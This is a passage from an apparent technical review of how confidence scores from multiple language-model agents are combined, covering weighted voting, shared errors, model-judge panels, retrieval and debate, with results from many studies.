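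Xu and colleagues don't say how their mean-confidence baseline treats dissenting agents, but this can be partly inferred from their results. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. For Mistral-7B on GSM-Hard, this limits the baseline's average confidence to 0.251 + 0.174, or about 0.42. For a single neutral reply, the limit is 0.95, and the true average is probably close to that because language models are mostly overconfident. Unless the cautious prompts lowered the scores drastically, a plain mean of all five scores would be well above 0.42. The baseline therefore probably counts dissenters as zero or uses the share of total confidence. If so, DirEAG beat a sensible average and not the kind of mean that gave 0.78 in the example.

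The comparison also favours DirEAG because only DirEAG had a final correction fitted on labelled questions. Xu and colleagues therefore tested a version that kept this correction but counted answers and ignored the stated scores. Its ECE was lower than full DirEAG's in four of the nine combinations. Using the stated scores improved the Brier score in six combinations and raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. The largest benefit was for Gemma-2-9B on GSM-Hard, where the Brier score fell from 0.183 to 0.168 and AUROC rose from 0.784 to 0.827. Without the final correction, DirEAG's ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.43. Most of DirEAG's good calibration thus comes from the final correction, and the stated scores add a modest amount of information.

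The extra state's average probability was consistently higher when none of the five replies was correct than when the chosen answer was right.

All five replies came from the same small model, so these results don't show how DirEAG would work for a group of different models. Such a group would need a separate b and w for each model, and enough labelled questions to estimate them. Xu and colleagues chose small models because the strongest models make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic problems to test their calibration.

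### Answer agreement as a confidence score

Vote share avoids the distortions in the confidence scores agents state because it doesn't use those scores. But it is coarse, since with five replies the most common answer can only have a share of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

Collecting more replies makes the measure of agreement finer but doesn't make it a better guide to the truth. With repeated calls to one model, agreement approaches the model's probability of producing the answer. If a model answers 36 in 80% of its replies, agreement approaches 0.8 whether or not 36 is right. Agreement is therefore well calibrated only if the model's errors scatter over many answers in the right proportion, as Qwen2.5-7B's evidently did on GSM8K. Its ECE of 0.213 on GSM-Hard is consistent with the model often repeating the same mistake.

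A related score uses the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely the replies are spread across the candidate answers. If five replies split 3–2 or 3–1–1, the leading answer has a vote share of 0.6 either way, but the 3–1–1 split has higher entropy and so gets a lower confidence score. It may not deserve one, since two votes for a single rival may be a stronger challenge than one vote each for two rivals. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the entropy score had a lower ECE than vote share in five of nine combinations.

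Agreement can also help choose the answer. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) collected 128 replies from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They split the replies into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer but keeps only part of its vote, and it keeps more when its eight replies agree more. It gives the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar.

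This raised accuracy to 42.2%, from 40.7% with a majority vote of the 16 groups. The new rule was right and the majority vote was wrong on 366 questions, and the reverse was true on 185. Sakai and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the agreement scores and none to their attempts to favour better groups when passing votes on. However, their majority vote counts ties between groups as wrong and ignores how the replies within a group split, so a direct count of all 128 replies would have been a stronger baseline.

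When Sakai and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that its answers were true, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### Confidence-weighted voting

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. In the example, 42 wins by 2.4 to 1.5. Dividing both totals by five, or by the total confidence of 3.9, changes the reported score but not the winner.

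With three agents against two, weighting votes by confidence changes the result only if the minority's mean score is more than one and a half times the majority's. If the three had scores of 0.5 and the two had 0.9, the minority's answer would win by 1.8 to 1.5. But if all scores lie between 0.8 and 1, the two can total at most 2.0 and the three at least 2.4, so the majority always wins. Language models tend to state scores near the top of the scale, so a weighted vote often picks the same answer as a majority vote and the scores matter only for breaking ties.

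In theory, raw confidence isn't the ideal weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best one for agents with known accuracies that choose among K options:

weight = ln((K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The derivation assumes that the agents' answers are independent given the correct option, and that shuffling the options has spread each agent's errors evenly over the wrong labels. With four options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, and one that guesses at random gets zero. One 90% agent therefore outweighs two 60% agents combined, so a group of these three should use the 90% agent's answer.

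If all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is best. Ai and colleagues apply this to repeated calls to one model. Their rule uses only the answers and each agent's average accuracy, so confidence scores can still help if a model tends to score its correct answers to a question higher than its incorrect ones.

If the scores are calibrated and the agents have separate evidence, each score can replace the accuracy in the formula. Suppose 42 and 36 are the only possible answers and are equally likely before the agents respond. The odds from the three agents that answered 42 multiply to 9 × 4 × 2.33 = 84, and the odds from the two that answered 36 multiply to 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The combined odds for 42 are 84/13.5 = 6.2, a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.58 from the linear pool. The 0.86 would be far too high if the agents were five calls to one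 model, because those calls share most of their errors.

Tests of weighted votes have had mixed results. In an early comparison that Tillmann reviews, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that weights adjusted for the models' overconfidence did slightly better than raw scores or no weights. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested weighted votes on eight classification tasks, using 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy was 73.1% with a majority vote, 75.3% with three verbal levels of confidence weighted from 1 to 3, and 78.3% with confidence scores from 0 to 10 as weights. The majority vote used replies to a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may come from different answers rather than from the weights. An unweighted vote on the same replies as the weighted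 votes would have shown how much.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using agents that search for documents before answering. It ran each of five models eight times per question on four question sets. After each run, a separate call asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the accuracy of four kinds of vote, averaged over the five models.

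| Questions | One run | Plain majority | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Overlap with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 38.8% | 49.6% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.3% | 70.4% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| GAIA | 73.4% | 80.6% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| FRAMES | 84.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, less accurate in six and equally accurate in two. It helped all five models on BrowseComp, the hardest set, by 1.3 to 7.6 percentage points. On FRAMES, where single runs were mostly right, it helped one model slightly and lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 88% to 84%. Most combinations had 150 questions or fewer, so a one-point difference amounts to one or two questions.

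The token-probability weights use the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words as it wrote them. These weights work poorly for search agents because the agents copy so much from the documents they retrieve. In one model's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the typical run took 93% of its content words from those documents. A copied word gets a high probability because it is already in the model's context, whether or not the document is relevant. Runs on the same question therefore get similar weights. Across all 20 combinations, questions that every run got wrong still received 82% to 97% of the highest average score.

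Kook and colleagues instead weight each run by the share of words in its final answer that appear in its best-matching document. This did at least as well as the plain majority and the token-probability weights in all 20 combinations. Adding stated confidence to the overlap weights improved results in nine of the 20, but the researchers chose how much to add using results on the same questions, so the improvement is probably overstated.

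Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful weights. Suppose a model scores every reply to an easy question 0.9 and every reply to a hard question 0.3, and is right on 90% of the easy replies and 30% of the hard ones. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and they separate right from wrong replies fairly well over the whole set. But all the replies to any one question have the same weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

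*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and compares three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One method rewards the model for being much more confident in partial solutions that are likely to succeed than in those that aren't. After this training, weighting answers by confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. After training that rewarded only correct answers, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.3%. In both cases, a small added network estimated confidence from the model's internal activity.

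The third method trained the model to state its confidence in words and rewarded it for a low squared error. Weighting replies by these scores lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. Half of the scores were 0.01 or lower and many of the others were near 0.5, so they were little help in ranking replies to the same question.

Before using confidence scores as weights, it makes sense to calculate AUROC within questions, comparing right and wrong replies only when they answer the same question. Questions whose replies are all right or all wrong drop out. If the result is near 0.5, a plain majority vote is the better choice, even if the scores look informative over the whole set.

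## Judging factual claims when agents share a false belief

A confidence score for a whole answer is hard to act on when the answer is long, because some of its statements may be true and others false. Someone who has to decide what to publish or correct needs a truthfulness estimate for each statement. A panel of agents can provide these in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
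2. Each agent gives a truth probability for each claim, without seeing the other agents' numbers.
3. A program averages the probabilities for each claim.
4. The user accepts claims with a high mean, rejects those with a low mean and refers the rest to a person.

### Scoring each claim

Each claim has to make sense by itself. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026), the model that splits an answer into claims writes each one in at most 15 words and replaces every pronoun with the name it stands for. For example, "It is the longest in Europe" becomes "The Danube is the longest river in Europe". The table gives invented scores for an answer with three claims.

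| Claim | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube rises in the Black Forest | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The Danube flows through four capital cities | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The Danube is the longest river in Europe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The mean of the three claims' probabilities, 0.63, estimates what share of the answer is true but doesn't identify the false claim. The probability that the whole answer is correct can't exceed the lowest of the three, 0.10.

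Every agent should score every claim, even one it would not have mentioned itself. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared ways to score claims in biographies written by five models. Scoring a claim by how strongly other answers supported it gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 when scoring it by how little they contradicted it. The second method probably did worse because an answer that never mentions a claim doesn't contradict it either.

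Confidence scores for single claims can also be well calibrated but poor at separating true claims from false ones. Abbasli and colleagues used one verifier per claim, not a panel, and used labelled questions to correct its scores. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the corrected scores had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a corrected score based on the probability of the whole answer. But their Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.165), and so was their AUROC (0.623 against 0.765).

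### Choosing thresholds from costs

The thresholds depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose that accepting a false claim costs 20, rejecting a true one costs 5, and asking a person, who always gets it right, costs 1. For a claim with truth probability p, the expected costs are

accept: 20 × (1 − p)

reject: 5 × p

refer: 1

Accepting is cheapest when p is above 0.95, rejecting is cheapest when p is below 0.20, and referral is cheapest in between.

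| Claim | Mean | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in the Black Forest | 0.98 | 0.40 | 4.90 | 1.00 | accept |
| Four capital cities | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | refer |
| Longest in Europe | 0.10 | 18.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | reject |

If nobody can check claims, the only threshold is 0.80, where accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 4. Referral is therefore never worthwhile if its expected loss is more than 4.

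These thresholds are right only if the means are calibrated. If just 87% of the claims above 0.95 are true, the average loss from accepting one is 20 × 0.13 = 2.6, and referring them all would lose less.

Labelled claims can test how often claims above a confidence threshold are false. Suppose 59 labelled claims have mean confidence above 0.95 and all 59 are true. If the real error rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so an error rate that high is unlikely. Anyone who tries several thresholds on the same claims needs a stricter test, because one may pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of thresholds tried.

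As with error ranges, the labelled claims have to resemble the new ones, so testing the panel on simple geography facts wouldn't show how it handles popular myths.

### When a high score marks a popular falsehood

Suppose five agents give a popular myth probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. The mean is 0.96, so the claim passes the threshold. A well-known truth could get the same five scores, so the mean and spread can't distinguish the myth from the truth, even with more agents that learned the same myth.

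Three studies measured how often agents are wrong when they agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B each of its medical exam questions eight times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

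| Agents | Questions | Share with agreement | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight calls to Qwen3-8B, unanimous | MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| Eight calls to Qwen3-8B, unanimous | MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |
| 50 calls to GPT-4.1, at least 80% agree | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 48% |
| Nine models, unanimous | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 32% | 9.1% |

Nine independent judges, each individually as accurate as Kohli's, would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be matters of judgment.

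Agreement is a much better sign that an answer is correct when the agents are different models and the questions are within their abilities. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for only 6 of 198 GPQA problems and none of 530 maths problems. Two of those six answers were correct but formatted differently from the answer key. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram.

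Abbasli and colleagues also tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, but the result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.412, which they attribute to the model confidently making false claims.

The study's other results don't fit this explanation. The error rate for GPT-4o's answers, ranked by confidence and averaged over every possible cutoff, was only 0.2%. Yet the confidence scores ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not (AUROC 0.370). Both figures are possible only if the study counted nearly all the answers as correct. In that case, the scores were too low rather than too high, and the test provides little evidence about confident falsehoods.

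### Measuring shared mistakes

On multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is how often two models pick the same option when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculates this rate for every pair of models in two public collections of results.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
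|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random figure assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracted three quarters of all mistakes, two models that both erred independently would still pick the same wrong option 59% of the time. So the 60% doesn't prove that the models copied their mistakes from the same source. Whether they did hardly matters for averaging, because a tempting wrong option shifts the group's answer in the same direction either way.

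Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and size.

This measure doesn't work for true-or-false claims. Two agents that are both wrong about such a claim always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same claims. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure, CAPA, that covers both cases:

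CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, if each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities. For one question with options o, it is Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), and the measure averages this over all questions. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has K options, then

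chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1)

Suppose two agents each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly and agree on 90% of them. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Both agents are wrong on 15% of the claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. A panel of the most accurate models available may therefore make the most similar mistakes.

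*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 did.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this is the share of wrong models that picked the most popular wrong option, it isn't comparable with Kim's figures, because it is automatically 100% on any question that only one model gets wrong.

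A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't show which one.

Not all of these shared mistakes were false beliefs. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

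Probabilities show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This correlation is harder to interpret because, as in the other forecasting tests, part of it comes from chance in the events rather than from the agents.

### Tests of averaged truthfulness scores

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 language models how likely news headlines were to be real. Half the headlines were genuine, and the researchers had altered the rest by swapping the groups mentioned, for example by changing "men" to "women" in a headline about who felt better off. The models answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to values from 0 to 1.

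| Group of eight | Plain mean | Learned weights for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Language models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Language models with the best scores on a general test | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| People and the best-scoring language models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Individual models were right about 61% of the time on average, and the plain mean improved on that by four percentage points. GPT-4o alone did better, at 72.1%. Averaging helped people more, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 61.1%, because their mistakes overlapped less.

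The averaged scores also kept the models' stereotypes. For genuine headlines about ethnicity, the 18 models rated good news about White people 0.24 higher, on average, than good news about African Americans, and the mean of eight models had the same gap. Averaging can make a shared bias easier to detect. For the altered headlines about gender, the models' average showed a statistically significant bias, although only a minority of the models did individually.

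The learned weights, which required labelled headlines, reduced the ethnicity gap to 0.14 for randomly chosen models and to 0.04 for the mix of people and the best-scoring models. Abels and Lenaerts measured accuracy and bias but not calibration, so their test doesn't show whether headlines with a mean of 0.8 were real 80% of the time.

*VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of claims for testing automated fact-checkers, takes its numerical scores from four language models. On 204 claims, the combined scores had a mean squared error of 0.034 against human ratings, lower than that of any of the four models alone. Removing claims on which the models strongly disagreed reduced the error only from 0.035 to 0.034. Because the error is measured against human ratings, it can't reveal a mistake that the models and the raters share.

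Another approach is to learn from past patterns of agreement. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) trains a system that uses the models' agreement and disagreement to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, and reports that these estimates are better calibrated than the models' own confidence. Like the weights for headlines, this system needs labelled data.

### Panels of model judges

Many developers use language models to judge other models' answers, often in panels. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39.

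The researchers then compared a "fuser" with four ways of counting votes. The fuser is a model that reads every judge's choice, confidence and critique before making its own decision. The entropy-weighted vote gives more weight to judges whose confidence is less ambiguous. The last row of the table comes from a separate test that used only one model.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
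| Qwen3-235B judging alone | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.16 |
| Confidence-weighted vote (also with square roots) | 80.0% | 0.104 | 0.16 |
| Entropy-weighted vote | 81.7% | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 0.064 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 0.441 | 0.44 |
| Majority of ten calls to DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4% | 0.072 | 0.11 |

Qwen3-235B as fuser overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. But of the 12 fusers tested, only three were more accurate than the entropy-weighted vote, and only two had a lower ECE. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate as a fuser (68.6%) than when judging alone (76.9%). Reading the critiques therefore helps only if the fuser is suitable, and finding a suitable one requires labelled examples. Ten calls to DeepSeek-R1 came within a percentage point of the best fuser's accuracy and had a slightly better Brier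 score, so a panel was not needed for much of the gain.

Similar judges also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Their majority vote did worse than the best single judge on two of three datasets, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, and was no more than 0.2 points better on the third.

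A panel can also favour answers from models like its own members. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which combines several judges, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. The agents that check a text's claims should therefore not include the model that wrote it.

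### What retrieved evidence changes

Searching for documents can correct a false belief that all the agents share, because it gives them information they didn't learn in training. Searching every claim is expensive, so some systems search only when the model is unsure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a confidence estimate to choose whether to answer directly, run a targeted search or run a deeper one. It reports gains of up to 15.2% on false claims over other fact-checkers that use language models. But such a system may never search for evidence about a myth if the model is confident that it's true.

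Wang and colleagues search for evidence against answers on which all eight model calls agree. The model writes queries to find support for other answers, and the system retrieves documents and repeats all eight calls with those documents in the prompt. On three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original answer was wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Asking the model to challenge its answer without documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA.

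A changed answer is still a reason to refer the question to a person rather than adopt the new answer. In a version of the MedQA test with neutral instructions, the documents changed 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%), so most of the changes were away from a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues combined this test with a measure of how well the eight explanations supported one another. They chose a threshold using the kind of error test described above, with a limit of 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. Under the penalties in the earlier example, 9.0% would still be too high, because accepting an answer would carry an average penalty of 1.8, compared with 1 for referring it.

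Retrieval can also create a shared error. Suppose three agents give a false claim probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and then all read the same mistaken article. If each agent multiplies its odds by 20 in response, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.90 and 0.93. The article has raised the mean from 0.30 to 0.89 and brought the agents into closer agreement.

Retrieved documents easily change some models' answers. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test with Llama-3.1-8B, the documents changed up to 28.3% of its unanimous correct answers. All eight calls received the same documents, so a majority vote offered little protection.

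Giving agents different search services or different documents reduces this risk, but only if the documents are independent. Ten news sites that reprint one press release are one source. Each agent should list its sources with its score so that a person can trace them to their origin. If every high score depends on the same original document, a person should review the claim even when the mean is above the threshold.

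## Averaging after agents have talked, or when one misreports

Suppose five agents give a claim probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 before they see one another's answers. The mean is 0.5. In discussion, the fifth agent persuades the others, and the answers become 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is now 0.8, but the numbers don't show why it rose. The new mean is the better estimate if the fifth agent found a decisive document. If it only argued well, the other four answers are now partial copies of its opinion.

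Discussion has also cut the variance of the answers from 0.044 to 0.004. This variance is the amount by which the mean's squared error is lower than the agents' average squared error, so averaging now contributes almost nothing. Any improvement must come from the agents' own answers becoming more accurate.

### Debate against voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models discussion as counting. Each agent starts with a count for every possible answer, such as 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. In each round it sees everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. With five such agents, three answers are right on average, so the expected counts after one round are 9 and 6, and the probability is still 0.6.

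Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's expected probability of being right stays the same from round to round if the agents whose answers it receives are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. A process with this property is called a martingale.

Discussion does change how often the agents agree, because all five have seen the same answers and their own answers shift together. In the example, one round of discussion raises the chance of a unanimous vote from 8.8% to 10.3%, but lowers the chance that a unanimous vote is right from 88.4% to 86.5%. The model leaves out the agents' reasons, so it can't represent an agent that recognizes a valid proof.

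Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting on seven question sets, using five copies of a small model. The debates ended in a majority vote too.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's loss came entirely from two sets of maths problems. On simple arithmetic, accuracy was 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate did at least as well as voting. Llama did better with voting on five of the seven sets. Telling agents to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority raised Qwen's accuracy after two rounds to about 76%, still slightly below its accuracy with a vote and no debate.

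Debate can also make agents more confident without making them more knowledgeable. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models privately stated their chance of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so the two chances should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% in the opening round and 83.3% in the closing round. Even models told that their odds were exactly 50% ended at 57.1%. The models were estimating their chance of winning an argument, so confidence may rise less when agents cooperate to find an answer.

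### Vote share under five communication patterns

Huang, Li and colleagues tested how communication between agents affects vote share as a confidence score in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (May 2026). They combined four open-weight models with five prompts to get 20 agents, and used 500 questions from each of five sets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of vote share in percentage points, and the estimated correlation between the errors of two agents with different models and prompts.

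| Pattern | What the agents see | ECE | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | 18.0 | 0.35 |
| Hub and spokes | One agent sees all the others' answers | 17.6 | 0.37 |
| Tree | Each agent above the bottom level sees two answers from below | 14.8 | 0.42 |
| Debate | All agents see all first answers and can revise once | 14.6 | 0.47 |
| Chain | Each agent sees the answers of those before it | 19.5 | 0.53 |

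Vote share can understate or overstate the chance that a group's answer is right. If 12 of 20 independent agents give the right answer and the other eight give eight different wrong ones, the vote share is only 0.60, although no other answer has more than one vote. This happened on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, where groups were right about 95% of the time but vote share was often much lower. In a chain, 12 agents may agree because 11 of them copied the first. Vote share in chains was far too high on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common false answers.

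These opposite errors explain how debate could make the agents' mistakes more alike and still have a lower ECE than independent answers. Discussion raises the vote share by pulling votes together, which corrects a share that was too low but worsens one that was already too high. The results for chains therefore varied almost twice as much between question sets as those for independent agents.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. In chains on TruthfulQA, 31.7% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong, and 9.5% of those that were wrong became right. Because most agents started out wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points.

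### Comparing a group with the same agents answering alone

Huang and colleagues' correction method, CAGE-CAL, uses the independent answers as a reference:

1. The agents answer a question with communication and, in a separate run, without it.
2. For each run, the method builds a graph of the agents. It links two agents if they tended to be right and wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The graph for the communicating group also links agents that could see each other's answers.
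3. A neural network converts each graph to a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other.
4. From both lists and their difference, it estimates the probability that the group's answer is right.

The next table compares this with simpler scores. Platt scaling adjusts vote share with an S-shaped curve fitted on labelled questions. The judge is a single language model that reads all the answers.

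| Confidence score | Mean ECE, five sets | ECE, TruthfulQA | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 25.2 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 8.2 | 9.8 | 0.728 |
| Judge, labelled "Collaborative Calibration" | 22.5 | 52.9 | 0.717 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 6.5 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling alone achieved about four fifths of CAGE-CAL's reduction in ECE. But it can't improve AUROC, because it gives the same score to every group with the same vote share, whether or not the agents copied one another.

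The comparison with independent answers contributed little. A version that used only the graph of the communicating group had an ECE of 7.0 and an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the independent run improved these to 6.8 and 0.819. The network also receives a numerical summary of each answer's text, so part of its advantage may come from recognizing the kinds of question that groups get wrong. Its AUROC improved most on BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes 23 kinds of task.

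### Studies in which discussion improved calibration

The 52.9 in the table comes from a test in which Huang and colleagues asked one model to imagine a discussion among experts and then give a probability. No agents exchanged arguments, and the score had no correction fitted on labelled questions, so this is not a result for the Collaborative Calibration method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. The figure shows that this judge was badly overconfident about popular misconceptions, on which the groups were right only 20% to 24% of the time.

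In the original method, agents based on three models answer the question and give confidence scores. A second group, all based on GPT-3.5, then defends these answers, with more agents assigned to the more popular ones. The agents rate one another's arguments, and a search tool checks doubtful premises. Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against, then votes again and gives a new confidence score.

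This method had the lowest ECE of those compared on four of six question sets. On questions about dates, its ECE was 0.055, against 0.092 for a baseline that combined stated confidence with agreement among six answers. But its Brier score beat that baseline's on only two of the six sets. On TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues also found that both ECE and Brier score were better after the discussion than before. The second group's different mix of models and its ability to search for new evidence could also explain the improvement.

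*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) presents ConfMAD, a debate system that shows each agent the other's confidence. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, sharing confidence raised accuracy from 78.3% to as much as 83.3%. The two models also ended in agreement in about 92% of cases, up from 83%.

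The improvement in calibration came mostly from Platt scaling. Without it, ECE after the debates was between 14 and 39 percentage points, depending on the models, the questions and the type of confidence score. With it, scores based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.5 to 7.1 points. On MMLU, the ECE of uncorrected stated confidence was 13.8 and 15.2 points for the two models before debating and 13.6 after. On BIGGSM, a set of harder calculations, it fell from 57 and 69 points to 37, so discussion may have helped there, although the scores remained far too high. (The figures from before and after come from different questions in the same sets.)

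Agents may also ignore one another's confidence scores, even when the scores are well calibrated. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train agents both to state calibrated confidence and to take other agents' confidence into account.

*Refine and Align*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, adapts Yang's method to questions about images. On yes-or-no questions about radiology scans, they report that debate reduced ECE from 0.375 to 0.146. The 0.375 is the ECE of Gemma 3 4B, the worst calibrated of the four models in the first group. The debating agents all ran on another of the four, Phi-4-multimodal, which had a lower ECE by itself (0.134) than after debate. On science questions, the debate's ECE of 0.270 was better than that of any of the four models alone (0.302 to 0.574). Pandey and colleagues did not report the average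 of the four models' answers without debate, so the gain could come from combining models rather than from discussion.

### Why the findings conflict

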